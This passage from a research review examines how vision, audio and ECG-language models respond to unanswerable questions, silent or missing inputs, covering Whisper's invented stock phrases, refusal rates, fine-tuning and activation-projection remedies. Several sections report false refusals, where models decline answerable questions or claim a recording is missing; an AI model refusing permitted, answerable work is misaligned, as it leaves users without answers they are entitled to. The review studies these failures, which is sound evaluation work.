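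Larger models did not reliably refuse more unanswerable questions. Across all the unanswerable categories in MMOOC, Qwen3-VL refused 18% of questions at 2 billion parameters, 35% at 8 billion and 31% at 30 billion. Qwen3.5 refused 31% at both 27 and 122 billion. In MoHoBench, the correlation between size and refusal rate was 0.46, so size accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Phi-3.5-Vision, with 4.2 billion parameters, refused 30% of the questions, four times as many as QVQ-72B.

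Larger models did better in some families. When the right option was missing in MM-UPD, InternVL2's dual accuracy without instructions rose from 6.8% at 2 billion parameters to 43.5% at 40 billion. But LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 22.2% at half a billion parameters to 4.5% at 7 billion, even though the larger model was far more accurate on ordinary questions.

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* reports little correlation between ordinary accuracy and performance on unsolvable questions, but this holds only for prompts that don't mention declining. With those prompts, ordinary accuracy had correlations of 0.15 to 0.27 with dual accuracy. With an explicit instruction, they rose to about 0.65. Part of the correlation is built in, because dual accuracy also requires the right answer to the ordinary question. The correlations with accuracy on the unsolvable questions alone ranged from 0.07 to 0.42.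 General ability therefore seems to help a model more when the prompt explicitly allows declining.

### Asking the questions without images

Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on MMOOC questions without their images, to check whether the wording alone gave the answer away. Gemma 4 26B refused 92% of them, o1 78%, Claude Opus 4.6 62%, GPT-4o 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4%. The researchers conclude that some questions may contain verbal cues, or that some models are simply cautious, and treat the result as a diagnostic baseline.

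A third explanation is that a model notices the image is missing and correctly refuses, since no question about the image can then be answered. Gemma's 92% refusal rate could therefore reflect good judgment, while Gemini's 4% resembles the invented descriptions of missing images in the Phantom-0 test. A better control would also include the answerable questions. If a model refused both kinds equally often without images, the wording would not be revealing which questions are unanswerable.

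Models that refused more without the image also tended to refuse more with it (a correlation of about 0.7 across the 18 models). This suggests that part of a model's refusal rate on MMOOC comes from a general tendency to refuse. That tendency evidently didn't prevent Gemma from answering most of the answerable questions correctly.

### Changing the prompt or the training

On MMOOC, telling Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse when necessary improved its results on unanswerable questions but worsened them on answerable ones. Prompting it to reason step by step gave a better balance, perhaps because it checked the premise before deciding whether to answer. Misleading instructions made o1 lose much of its lead, but adding noise to the images barely affected its accuracy on answerable questions.

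The researchers also fine-tuned three small models with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows the results, including scores on MMStar, a general test of visual understanding used to check whether the models' other abilities changed.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Quality of refusal reasons | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 76.0 | 14.5 | 64.19 |
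| Qwen3-VL-2B | Supervised | 90.0 | 27.0 | 58.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | DPO | 79.5 | 20.5 | 61.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 82.0 | 43.0 | 65.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Supervised | 84.0 | 49.5 | 61.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | DPO | 80.5 | 44.5 | 63.48 |
| InternVL3-2B | None | 82.0 | 27.5 | 60.77 |
| InternVL3-2B | Supervised | 80.0 | 41.0 | 56.43 |
| InternVL3-2B | DPO | 81.5 | 31.0 | 58.64 |

On MMOOC, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on answerable questions from 76 to 90 and nearly doubled the score for its refusal reasons. But its MMStar score fell from 64.19 to 58.95, and the other two models lost about four points. DPO improved the refusal reasons less and lowered MMStar performance by about two points.

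The loss on MMStar could come from false refusals or from damage to the models' other abilities, and the researchers don't report which. This matters because a prompt or a threshold might correct excessive caution but would not restore lost knowledge. The gain on answerable questions shows that refusals can improve without reducing accuracy on similar questions, so the trade-off may depend mainly on how far the training carries over to unrelated ones.

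### Which questions and formats produce each error

The average refusal rates of the 18 MMOOC models, calculated from the published results, show how much refusal depends on the combination of why a question is unanswerable and the answer format.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image or wording | 28% | 30% | 40% |
| False visual premise | 40% | 17% | 55% |
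| Uncertain spatial or physical context | 15% | 52% | 17% |
| Unclear logic or symbols | 24% | 23% | 29% |
| Missing background knowledge | 36% | 24% | 41% |

Forced answers were most common for spatial or physical questions in yes/no and open-ended form, such as which way a stack of blocks would fall when the image doesn't show what supports it. They were also common for false premises in multiple-choice form. If a question asks what a dog is holding and there is no dog, listing four objects makes the false premise easier to overlook than asking an open-ended question, which lets the model correct it.

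Multiple-choice options had mixed effects on refusals. For spatial and physical questions, they more than tripled the refusal rate, and the researchers suggest that they drew attention to the uncertainty. In VisionTrap, the options led to many more forced answers, and in MM-UPD they did so unless the prompt also explained how to decline. Even when the image was unrelated, the models refused only 39% of yes/no questions, compared with 62% of multiple-choice and 74% of open-ended questions, although the questions came from different benchmarks.

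There is less evidence on false refusals. The clearest cases come from prompts that make declining easy or prominent, such as VisionTrap's code for uncertainty and the refusal instruction in MMOOC. Open-ended questions that are only partly answerable probably cause false refusals too, because a model may reject the whole question when it could answer part of it. The 18 models were 44% accurate on these questions, compared with 70% for misleading premises and 77% for mismatched stories. However, the judges gave the models' reasoning an average of 59%, so some of the apparent failures were probably partial answers that did not match the answer key.

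## What do audio models produce from silence, noise and unanswerable questions?

A speech recogniser should return an empty transcript for a recording without speech, so any words it outputs are spurious additions, which researchers can count without a judge model. Most of this research concerns Whisper, an open recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Its decoder, which generates the transcript from the encoder's vectors, works like a language model and often produces a fluent sentence even when a recording contains little or no speech.

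Koenecke and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2024. According to Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

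### Whisper's stock phrases

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech. Most came from AudioSet, a large collection of sounds from YouTube. The researchers used AudioSet's labels to remove files with voices or singing, and excluded all music because the labels didn't reliably show whether anyone was singing. They also added 9,301 files of silence or artificial noise. With the language set to English, Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the files, not counting outputs that were only punctuation.

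The ten most common outputs accounted for over half of the invented transcripts, with "thank you" making up 24.8% and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. Others credited subtitlers, as in "subtitles by the amara org community". Barański and colleagues attribute these outputs to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data, which fits the tendency of networks to fall back on answers that were common in training.

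The kind of sound mattered only moderately, with rates ranging from 31% for background noise to 49% for sounds with an ambiguous source. Recording length mattered more. When the researchers cut or extended 200 of the files to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at 1 second, 12% at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. The same sound usually led to different text at different lengths, so most of these phrases are probably not mishearings, although "meow", another common output, may be an exception.

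Other studies report very different rates for the same model. Zolkepli tested it on clips from FSD50K, a library of labelled sounds, and found words in 89.9% of the outputs. No output was empty, if a lone full stop counts as output. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found text for only 21.4% of their FSD50K clips. They counted only transcripts that passed Whisper's own filter, which discards a transcript if the decoder puts the probability that the segment contains no speech above 0.6. Some production software doesn't offer this filter, so its users may see a rate closer to 89.9%.

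Ordinary speech tests can miss the problem. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 either produced words where a voice detector found no speech, or repeated a token at least six times in a row. About 55% of AudioSet clips met one of these conditions, compared with 0.4% of clips in GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube recordings that its makers had cut to the spoken parts.

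### Filtering the sound or the text

One remedy is to delete known stock phrases from the transcript. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of outputs that occurred more than four times in their tests and were rare in ordinary English. The second condition excludes "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people often say it. The researchers combined the list with a step that removes repeated text.

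Another remedy is a voice activity detector, a separate program that passes only the parts with speech to Whisper. To compare the two remedies, the researchers added non-speech sounds before or after short recordings of speech. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Without a remedy, the rate was 104.8%, which is above 100% because extra words count as errors. The phrase list and repetition step reduced it to 17.1%, a detector called Silero to 8.0%, and combining them all to 6.5%.

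The study also reports that the phrase list reduced detected hallucinations to zero. But the study counted only repeated text and phrases on the list as hallucinations, and the remedy deletes both, so the word error rate is much better evidence.

### Why training on silence alone failed

A more direct approach than filtering is to fine-tune the model itself on non-speech audio with an empty transcript as the target. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training data included such audio, and it produced words for only 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, and produced nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech. Its specialisation in Malay may explain part of this loss, because the phrases were in 83 languages.

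Zolkepli's own experiment, from September 2026, avoids that problem by comparing 33 pairs of fine-tuned models. Both models in a pair had the same settings and were trained on silence, music, noise and some ordinary Malay speech. One of them was also trained on 22,845 synthetic recordings of Whisper's stock phrases, with the correct transcripts, so its training data included examples where "thank you for watching" was the right output as well as examples where the right output was nothing.

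The table shows the original model and the pair that includes what Zolkepli considers the best result.

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Without spoken stock phrases | With spoken stock phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words produced for voice-free recordings | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Character error rate, average of 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

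In this pair, the model trained without the spoken phrases produced text less often, but it also missed nearly half of the phrases in the recordings. If most training examples have an empty transcript, a model can reduce its loss by becoming less likely to produce any text, without learning what distinguishes a spoken "thank you" from an invented one. When the same words are right for some recordings and wrong for others, the model can only distinguish the two cases by using the sound.

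Adding the spoken phrases to the training data reduced the text produced from voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. Every run used 16,000 training clips, so the models with spoken phrases learned from about 7,500 clips with an empty target and the others from about 12,300. The models trained on fewer empty-target clips still usually produced less unwanted text, which is strong evidence that Whisper doesn't need more of these clips. It is less clear that the stock phrases themselves made the difference, because Zolkepli didn't test the same number of ordinary spoken sentences, which might have worked as well.

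The best model also produced words for only one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). The sample of voice-free recordings is much larger, at 4,421, but Zolkepli had collected them largely because large-v3 produced words for them. The 99.9% is therefore mostly a result of the selection, and 47.8% is the share of known failures that remained after training. The gain in recovered phrases may also be partly specific to the test, because the test recordings came from the same kind of speech synthesis as the training recordings.

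Every fine-tuned model did worse than the original on the test of 58 languages, but most of the English results hardly changed, so testing only in English would have missed the main drawback.

### Changing the decoder's activations

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method, also from September 2026, requires no retraining. They recorded the decoder's activations for two groups of non-speech clips: those for which Whisper produced text, and those for which it correctly produced nothing. They paired the clips, subtracted the second group's activations from the first's, and found the few directions in which the groups differed most. When Whisper runs, their method removes those directions from the activations h at one layer:

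h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the chosen directions, and α sets how much of them to remove. For large-v3, the method uses four directions and α = 1, which removes them completely. This raises the decoder's estimated probability of no speech, so Whisper's filter discards more of the transcripts. The "gated" version changes the activations only if Whisper's initial estimate is at least 5%.

The table shows results for large-v3. The first column averages results over three sets of non-speech clips, and the other two are for clear English speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

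| Method | Text for non-speech | Word error rate | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with its own filter | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Phrase list | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Voice activity detector (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Projection on every input | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

The gated version left only about one percentage point less invented text than the voice detector, and it discarded nearly 3% of the speech clips, whereas the detector discarded none. The researchers describe the gated version as a favourable trade-off, but its main advantage is that it needs no second program. Other parts of WhisperX may account for some of its low error rate, since it also did better than the original Whisper.

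The phrase list did much worse here than in Barański and colleagues' study. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made their own list from 1,200 clips instead of using the published one, so they tested a weaker filter.

Neither study from September 2026 shows whether retraining or projection is better. The projection results include Whisper's no-speech filter, so they would not apply to software without it. Retraining raised the English word error rate by about 0.6 points, compared with 2.1 for gated projection. But the projection study did not test other languages, where most of the accuracy loss from retraining occurred.

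### Captions of silent clips

Unlike Whisper, which only transcribes, general audio-language models also describe sounds and answer questions about them. The right response to silence is therefore a statement that nothing was found, rather than an empty output. Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to describe the speech in two silent clips from *MECAT*, their benchmark of about 20,000 short clips.

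Only Qwen3-Omni-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in both clips. Twelve models described speech in at least one clip. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported the words "I'm gonna be a daddy", while MiMo-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 reported "Thank you", Whisper's most common hallucination. The remaining two models described machines, instruments or a door instead of speech.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall caption score in the benchmark, but for one of the silent clips it described a man delivering "a dramatic monologue". Two clips are far too few to estimate how often this error happens, and the prompt asked for a caption "describing the speech content", which implies that there is some.

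MECAT also penalises generic filler. A caption such as "a man is speaking" is true of thousands of clips, so Niu and colleagues check whether a caption fits its own clip better than captions written for other clips do. If it ranks r-th out of N, its discriminability is 1 − r/N. The final score is the harmonic mean of discriminability and the caption's similarity to a reference description. With 1,000 clips and a similarity of 0.5, a caption that ranks 10th scores 0.66 and one that ranks 500th scores 0.50. Filler therefore loses marks but still gets a moderate score, and the method doesn't distinguish a vague caption from a wrong one that ranks equally low.

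### Unanswerable questions about sounds

*AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) adapts the three unsolvable cases from vision tests to sound. A model might have to identify a barking dog from a list without "dog", choose between "happy" and "sad" when asked which instrument is playing, or give the dog's colour from its bark. The correct choice in each case is an option such as "None of the above".

They report conditional accuracy, which counts an unanswerable question only if the model got the original version right, so a model that can't recognise a bark gets no credit for rejecting the question. The table shows the results for animal sounds. Where there are two numbers, the second is for a prompt to reason step by step about whether the question was answerable.

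| Model | Original questions | Right option missing | Unsuitable options | Unsuitable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% → 59.1% | 83.6% → 91.6% | 86.5% → 89.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% → 31.9% | 0.4% → 35.8% | 0.7% → 35.1% |
| BALSa-MA | 96.4% | 74.9% → 96.9% | 90.2% → 97.8% | 79.5% → 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 80.0% |

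As with images, the models usually found it hardest to notice that the correct option was missing. The best performer, BALSa-MA, is Kuan and Lee's own model. The large gains from the second prompt suggest that the models could often recognise the problem but chose an option because the format led them to. Kuan and Lee also found that telling the models when to choose "None of the above" helped all of them.

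However, "None of the above" seems to be offered only when it is the right answer. If so, a model could choose it every time without being marked wrong, and the test can't show whether the step-by-step prompt also caused false refusals.

Conditional accuracy can also be based on very few questions. The published percentages for animal sounds fit a set of 360 questions. An older model called LTU got 5% of them right, which would be 18 questions. Its conditional accuracy of 61.1% for missing options, higher than Gemini's, would then be 11 out of 18.

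### Unrelated answers and refusals in HalluAudio

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, built a larger test with 5,720 questions about speech, environmental sounds and music, and let the models reply freely. A program sorts the replies into answers and refusals. Two of its measures concern the failures discussed here:

unrelated ratio = unrelated wrong replies to yes/no questions / all wrong replies to yes/no questions

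false refusal rate = refusals / all questions

The unrelated ratio is the share of a model's wrong replies that are unrelated, so it doesn't measure how often the model produces unrelated text. A model with 10 wrong replies, 5 of them unrelated, has a ratio of 50%. A model with 100 wrong replies to the same questions, 20 of them unrelated, has a ratio of 20%, even though it gave four times as many unrelated replies.

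The second measure, called the "false refusal rate", is an ordinary refusal rate. Its denominator includes all the questions in a domain, even those about speech that isn't there. These make up 364 of the 2,200 questions in the speech domain, so a model that declined only those would have a "false refusal rate" of 16.5%. The study also gives refusal rates for each type of question, which are easier to interpret. A third measure, conditional accuracy, is meant to show accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" answers, but its formula is the same as for plain accuracy.

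One task pairs the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" with 192 recordings that contain no intelligible speech. Ten of the eleven models answered correctly less than 9% of the time, including three that never did. For one recording of noise, Phi-4-Multimodal reported "and subscribe for more videos!" and MiMo-Audio reported "Thank you for watching!", phrases much like those Whisper produces. GPT-4o-Audio produced a sentence about the rising cost of higher education. Llama-Omni offered to help and asked what the user wanted to know about the weather, which is unrelated to both the recording and the question.

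The exception was Llama-Omni2, which scored 99.93%. Given the same recording, it replied that it didn't have access to it. Zhao and colleagues list this reply as an error, but the model could hardly have scored so highly unless the program accepted such replies. Its score is therefore poor evidence that it could recognise noise.

Another task asks what a woman says in a recording in which no woman speaks. The right reply is to point this out. In the published example, six models gave non-answers instead:

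| Model | Reply |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Apologises and declines to answer |
| Llama-Omni | Asks for more context or a clearer question |
| Llama-Omni2 | Knows of no such recording and asks for details |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Cannot answer because there is no audio clip |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Cannot help with identifying specific speakers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Needs the recording and asks for it |

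Zhao and colleagues call these false refusals because the recording is enough to tell that no woman is speaking. *MoHoBench*, the vision test with free-form questions, counts declining a question with a false premise as correct, so it would probably have accepted several of them. The reasons given in the replies are more informative here than the label. Three of the replies wrongly imply that the recording is missing or unknown, and GPT-4o-Audio's reply looks more like a privacy rule than a judgement about the sound.

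Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average accuracy on speech, 16.6%, and refused often in all three domains. It correctly judged whether a recording contained a given sound only 10% of the time, but it identified 83.6% of the animal sounds in AQUA-Bench. The tasks differ, but the large gap and the model's replies requesting the file suggest that some recordings may not have reached it, in which case its refusals may have been sensible.

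### Missing evidence in spoken passages

A harder case is a recording that contains clear speech on the right subject but not the answer. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (November 2026), Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on such questions and compared it with a two-step system, in which Whisper transcribes the recording and a text model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers from the transcript. If the two-step system correctly abstains, the recording must contain enough information to show that the answer is missing, and Qwen2-Audio's errors would come from poor reasoning rather than poor speech recognition.

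Their first test, which used 40 unanswerable and 60 answerable questions about passages read by a synthetic voice, seemed to show this. Qwen2-Audio answered 92.5% of the unanswerable questions. When instructed to say if the audio lacked the information, it answered 17.5% of them, but it also refused 61.7% of the answerable ones. With the same instruction, the two-step system answered 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones.

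The result disappeared when the researchers used recordings of human readers and questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for which crowdworkers were told to make the unanswerable questions look answerable. When given the instruction, Qwen2-Audio gave forced answers to 69.8% of the unanswerable questions and the two-step system to 67.7%.

Nesterenko and colleagues asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human readings of the same passages to separate the effect of the voice from that of the questions. The table shows forced answers with the instruction to abstain.

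| System | First test: generated questions, synthetic voice | SQuAD questions, synthetic voice | SQuAD questions, human voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Whisper, then Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5% | 11.1% | 65.9% |

The voice made no significant difference to Qwen2-Audio but a very large one to the two-step system. Nesterenko and colleagues attribute this to Whisper, which makes more transcription errors with human speakers. For example, it transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario". Such errors explain wrong answers to answerable questions more easily than forced answers to unanswerable ones, since a garbled name doesn't supply a missing fact. The errors may make it harder for the text model to tell that a fact is missing, but the study didn't test this.

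For Qwen2-Audio, the questions mattered far more than the voice. That comparison is less strict, because the first test also used other passages and longer recordings, and Qwen2-Audio can process only the first 30 seconds of a recording. Both systems use models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current systems behave. But a benchmark with synthetic voices and easily recognised unanswerable questions can still make a system look far more cautious than it is.

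### A probe before the answer

Since the instruction didn't solve the problem on human speech, Nesterenko and colleagues tested whether Qwen2-Audio's activations could be used to predict wrong answers. They recorded the activations after the model had processed the recording and the question but before it began to answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict how many of ten sampled replies would be wrong. They used only the 235 unanswerable questions, where any definite answer is wrong, and kept questions about the same passage together when splitting the data so that the probe couldn't rely on recognising passages.

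The best probe had an AUC of 0.773, so 77% of the time it ranked a question the model would answer anyway as riskier than one it would abstain from answering. Activations at the last position of the prompt were useful, but activations averaged over the audio positions gave results close to chance or below it. The risk of a forced answer therefore seems to show more in how the model combines the question with the recording than in how it represents the sound.

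Semantic entropy, a common alternative, measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. It scored 0.506, which is no better than chance. It can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, and on 92% of the unanswerable questions, all ten samples led to the same verdict, usually a forced answer.

The probe's result is tentative. The probe is the best of 16 versions, and its 95% interval is wide (0.671 to 0.863) because the model abstained on only 25 of the 235 questions. The researchers suggest using the probe to decide whether the model should answer, but they didn't evaluate it on answerable questions. If it also assigns those a high risk, it would turn many of the model's correct answers into false refusals.

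## Do models for ECG, motion and wearable sensors depend on the signal they are given?

Few people can tell whether a model's description fits a heart trace or a column of acceleration values, so a sensor-language model could ignore its signal without users noticing. A false "thank you" in the transcript of a silent recording is easier to catch, because anyone can play the recording. Published tests suggest that several sensor-language models do use the signal, but one kept about two-thirds of its accuracy without it. Hardly any study counts how often such models produce unrelated text or decline to answer.

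### Numbers, plots and vectors

The simplest way to give a language model a signal is to write the readings into the prompt as numbers, but this takes many tokens. Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025), in *SensorLM*, used watch data with 26 measurements for every minute of the day, so writing out one day would take more than 200,000 tokens. When they tested two general language models, they used ten-minute averages instead, in which a six-minute walk is only a small change in one or two rows. A new device can add another problem, because the same column may have different units or a different sampling rate.

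ECG-Byte is a more compact code. It rescales each ECG so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, replaces each value with one of 26 letters, and merges common letter sequences into single tokens. As in OpenTSLM, rescaling removes the original scale. It also makes the code vulnerable to artefacts. If a loose electrode causes a spike ten times the height of the heartbeats, only about three letters are left to represent the heartbeats.

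*Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared ECG-Byte with plots and encoders. ECG-Byte came first in 9 of the 15 comparisons that had a statistically significant winner, but its accuracy fell from 11.1% to 2.5% when the researchers shortened the input from 1,024 tokens to 512. They attribute the drop to the loss of ECG tokens, but their rules always keep at least 500 ECG tokens, which would leave only about 12 for the question and the answer.

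An ECG plot gives a vision-language model much the same image a cardiologist sees, which is useful when the recorder can't export its readings. But machines differ in the scale, grid and arrangement of the 12 leads (views of the heart from different electrodes), and a model that has learned one layout may misread another. The main comparison used clean plots without wrinkles or handwriting, so it doesn't test this.

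Learned vectors avoid plotting but fix the format of the signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, cut a ten-second ECG with 250 samples per second into 50 patches. Each patch x contains 12 × 50 = 600 values, and a linear projection turns it into one vector for the language model:

z = Wx + b

Patch ELF's matrix W has 600 columns, so the model can't process a patch from a single-lead watch unless someone fills in the other 11 leads. A wrong sampling rate is harder to notice. If a recorder takes 500 samples per second and nobody converts them, each patch covers half the usual time, and a heart beating 60 times a minute appears to beat 30 times. All the experiments used the same number of leads, duration and sampling rate.

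*ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) converts ECGs from four collections to a common sampling rate, unit and lead order. This should reduce the differences between recorders, but the test patients came from the same four collections as the training patients, so the results give little evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital. Zhang and colleagues trained SensorLM only on data from Fitbit and Pixel Watch users, on days with at least one logged event. A model trained on such days might report an event even when the wearer did nothing, but they didn't test for this.

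### Three ECG tests that seem to disagree

Han and colleagues (2025) compared 11 systems on five metrics after adding noise to a random half of the ECGs. The noise had a standard deviation 5% as large as the ECG's own, and they also added a slow drift to half of the altered traces. No score changed by more than 0.13 percentage points. They conclude that the language models made little use of the signal.

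The test can't show whether that is true. The noise was meant to leave the waveform physiologically plausible, so a cardiologist's answers would probably not have changed either. Also, half of the ECGs were unaltered, so the effect on the altered ones could be twice the reported average.

Several of the same researchers ran a much harsher test on Patch ELF, which they had trained with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024. They kept the same questions but replaced the ECG with random noise or zeros, or removed it. Accuracy is the share of replies that exactly matched the reference answer, and F1 here measures how many words the reply and the reference answer shared.

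| Input | Accuracy | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real ECG | 58.6% | 61.8% |
| Question only | 39.9% | 44.3% |
| Zeros | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Random noise | 37.8% | 43.4% |

A drop of 19 to 21 points shows that the answers depend on the ECG in some way. But Han and colleagues say these results alone don't establish that the model understands the signal. The model might rely on one crude property, such as the heart rate. Patch ELF's training also included no examples with a missing ECG, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. A model trained on the questions alone might score higher than 39.9%, and the ECG's contribution would then be smaller than 19 points. A stricter test would keep the input familiar by pairing each question with the ECG of another patient for whom the right answer is different.

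Patch ELF scored 39.9% from the question alone, without the ECG. The paper lists nine results for earlier models that all had access to the ECG, and eight of them are lower. Only the best version of OpenTSLM did better, at 46.3%. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of this, but a model could evidently score competitively on this dataset mainly through its language prior.

In another experiment, the researchers kept W at its initial values and trained only the language model. Accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than when they trained both. Training only W gave 42.4%. They reasonably infer that performance depends mainly on the language model, but the ECG may still matter a lot. Even an untrained projection can pass on most of the information in a patch, and the language model can learn to interpret the resulting vectors.

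Selivanov and colleagues tested ECG-LLM, a model from July 2026, only qualitatively. Without an ECG, the model output a refusal to diagnose and a request for the trace. When they replaced the ECG with random noise, its output was no longer clinically coherent. They take this as a sign that its predictions need a structured ECG and don't come from the language prior alone.

Incoherent text is easier to notice than a confident diagnosis, such as when a vision model labeled a picture of random lines a "normal" ECG. But the right response to noise is to say that it isn't an ECG. Incoherence shows that the noise disturbed the language model, though it doesn't show that the model uses the right features of a real ECG. ECG-LLM's request for the missing trace may come partly from the format of its training prompts, which introduced the signal with "Here is the ECG:" and so make an absent ECG obvious.

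These results are compatible because the tests measure different things:

| Test | A model that reads ECGs well | A model that ignores them | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | Almost no change | No change | At most 0.13 points |
| No usable ECG, scored answers | Large drop | No change | Drop of 19 to 21 points in Patch ELF |
| No ECG, free reply | Asks for the trace | Gives a diagnosis | ECG-LLM asked for the trace |
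| Random noise, free reply | Says it is not an ECG | Gives a diagnosis | ECG-LLM lost coherence |

The systems may also differ in how much they use the ECG. Most of those in the 2025 comparison compressed the whole recording into one vector, whereas Patch ELF used 50. A version of ELF with one vector and the same language model scored 42.3%, barely above Patch ELF's score when given only the question.

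### Asking the same question about every patient

A different experiment with ECG-LLM gives stronger evidence than the noise check. Selivanov and colleagues used 5,442 ECGs from patients who had also had a heart ultrasound. For each of 11 findings, they gave the model an ECG and a question about that finding, then asked for a final "yes" or "no". The question was the same for every patient, so its wording couldn't help the model identify which patients had the finding.

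If the model ignored the ECG, its rate of "yes" answers would be about the same for patients with and without the finding. The table compares its overall rate with the rate among patients who had the finding. The last column is calculated from how common each finding was.

| Finding | "Yes" overall | "Yes" when present | Accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened wall of the left ventricle | 18.5% | 74.8% | 91.1% | 80.5% |
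| Narrowed aortic valve | 8.2% | 85.7% | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Weak pumping by the left ventricle | 32.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Fluid around the heart | 4.5% | 21.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Leaking pulmonary valve | 0.5% | 5.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% |

The answers about the first three findings clearly depend on the ECG, even for weak pumping, where the model was less accurate than a program that always answers "no". The model gave too many false alarms, but it answered "yes" far more often when the problem was present. For the leaking valve, the percentages correspond to about one correct detection among 20 cases, which is too few to judge. The model's 99.2% accuracy on this finding mostly reflects how rare the condition was.

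Dependence on the ECG doesn't show which information in it the model uses. The model could be relying on clues in the ECG to the patient's age and sex, which are related to heart disease. The final question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the test couldn't measure whether the model would decline to answer when an ECG is inconclusive.

In a separate test on measurements from heart MRI scans, some of ECG-LLM's results were close to what it would get by always choosing the most common category. The researchers suggest that the model may partly fall back on that category, as Kang and colleagues' account of unfamiliar inputs would predict.

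### When one form of the ECG is missing

Some models receive an ECG both as a signal and as a plot. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, tested whether either one was enough by removing the other. GEM, an earlier model, had a diagnosis score of 74.7 with both. With only the signal, its score fell by up to 28%, to about 54. The signal contains everything in the plot, so GEM had evidently learned to depend on the plot.

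ECG-R1's scores fell less, and it still did better with either form alone than GEM did with both. During training, the researchers randomly removed one form or swapped their order. They also prove a limit on the worst of the four resulting conditions (signal only, plot only, and both in either order):

R_max ≤ R_q / α

R_max is the average loss in the worst condition, R_q is the average loss over the training mixture, and α is the share of the rarest condition in that mixture. If each condition makes up a quarter of the mixture, the average loss in the worst condition is at most four times the overall average, because a quarter of that loss is included in the overall average. This limit doesn't cover noise, another patient's ECG or the absence of both forms, and the main experiments don't test these either.

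Jin and colleagues also compared the text each model produced from the signal alone with the text it produced from the plot alone. ECG-R1 scored 0.69 on word overlap (BLEU) and GEM scored 0.33. Agreement is useful when the reports are accurate, but a model that ignored both the signal and the plot and always wrote the same report would get a perfect score.

General models did much worse than ECG-R1 at interpreting ECGs. ECG-R1 scored 80.3 for diagnosis, GPT-5.1 Instant 31.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 13.4. The general models' reports often covered the expected headings but contained wrong findings. GPT-5.1 Instant scored higher for completeness than PULSE, a specialised model whose diagnosis score was more than twice as high, so a complete-looking report is poor evidence that a model has used the trace.

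The judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, also generated the example reports used to train ECG-R1, so its scores might be biased towards their style. But four cardiologists who rated 100 cases also preferred ECG-R1, giving its analysis 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.89 for GEM and 2.83 for GPT-5.1.

### Activities and datasets left out of training

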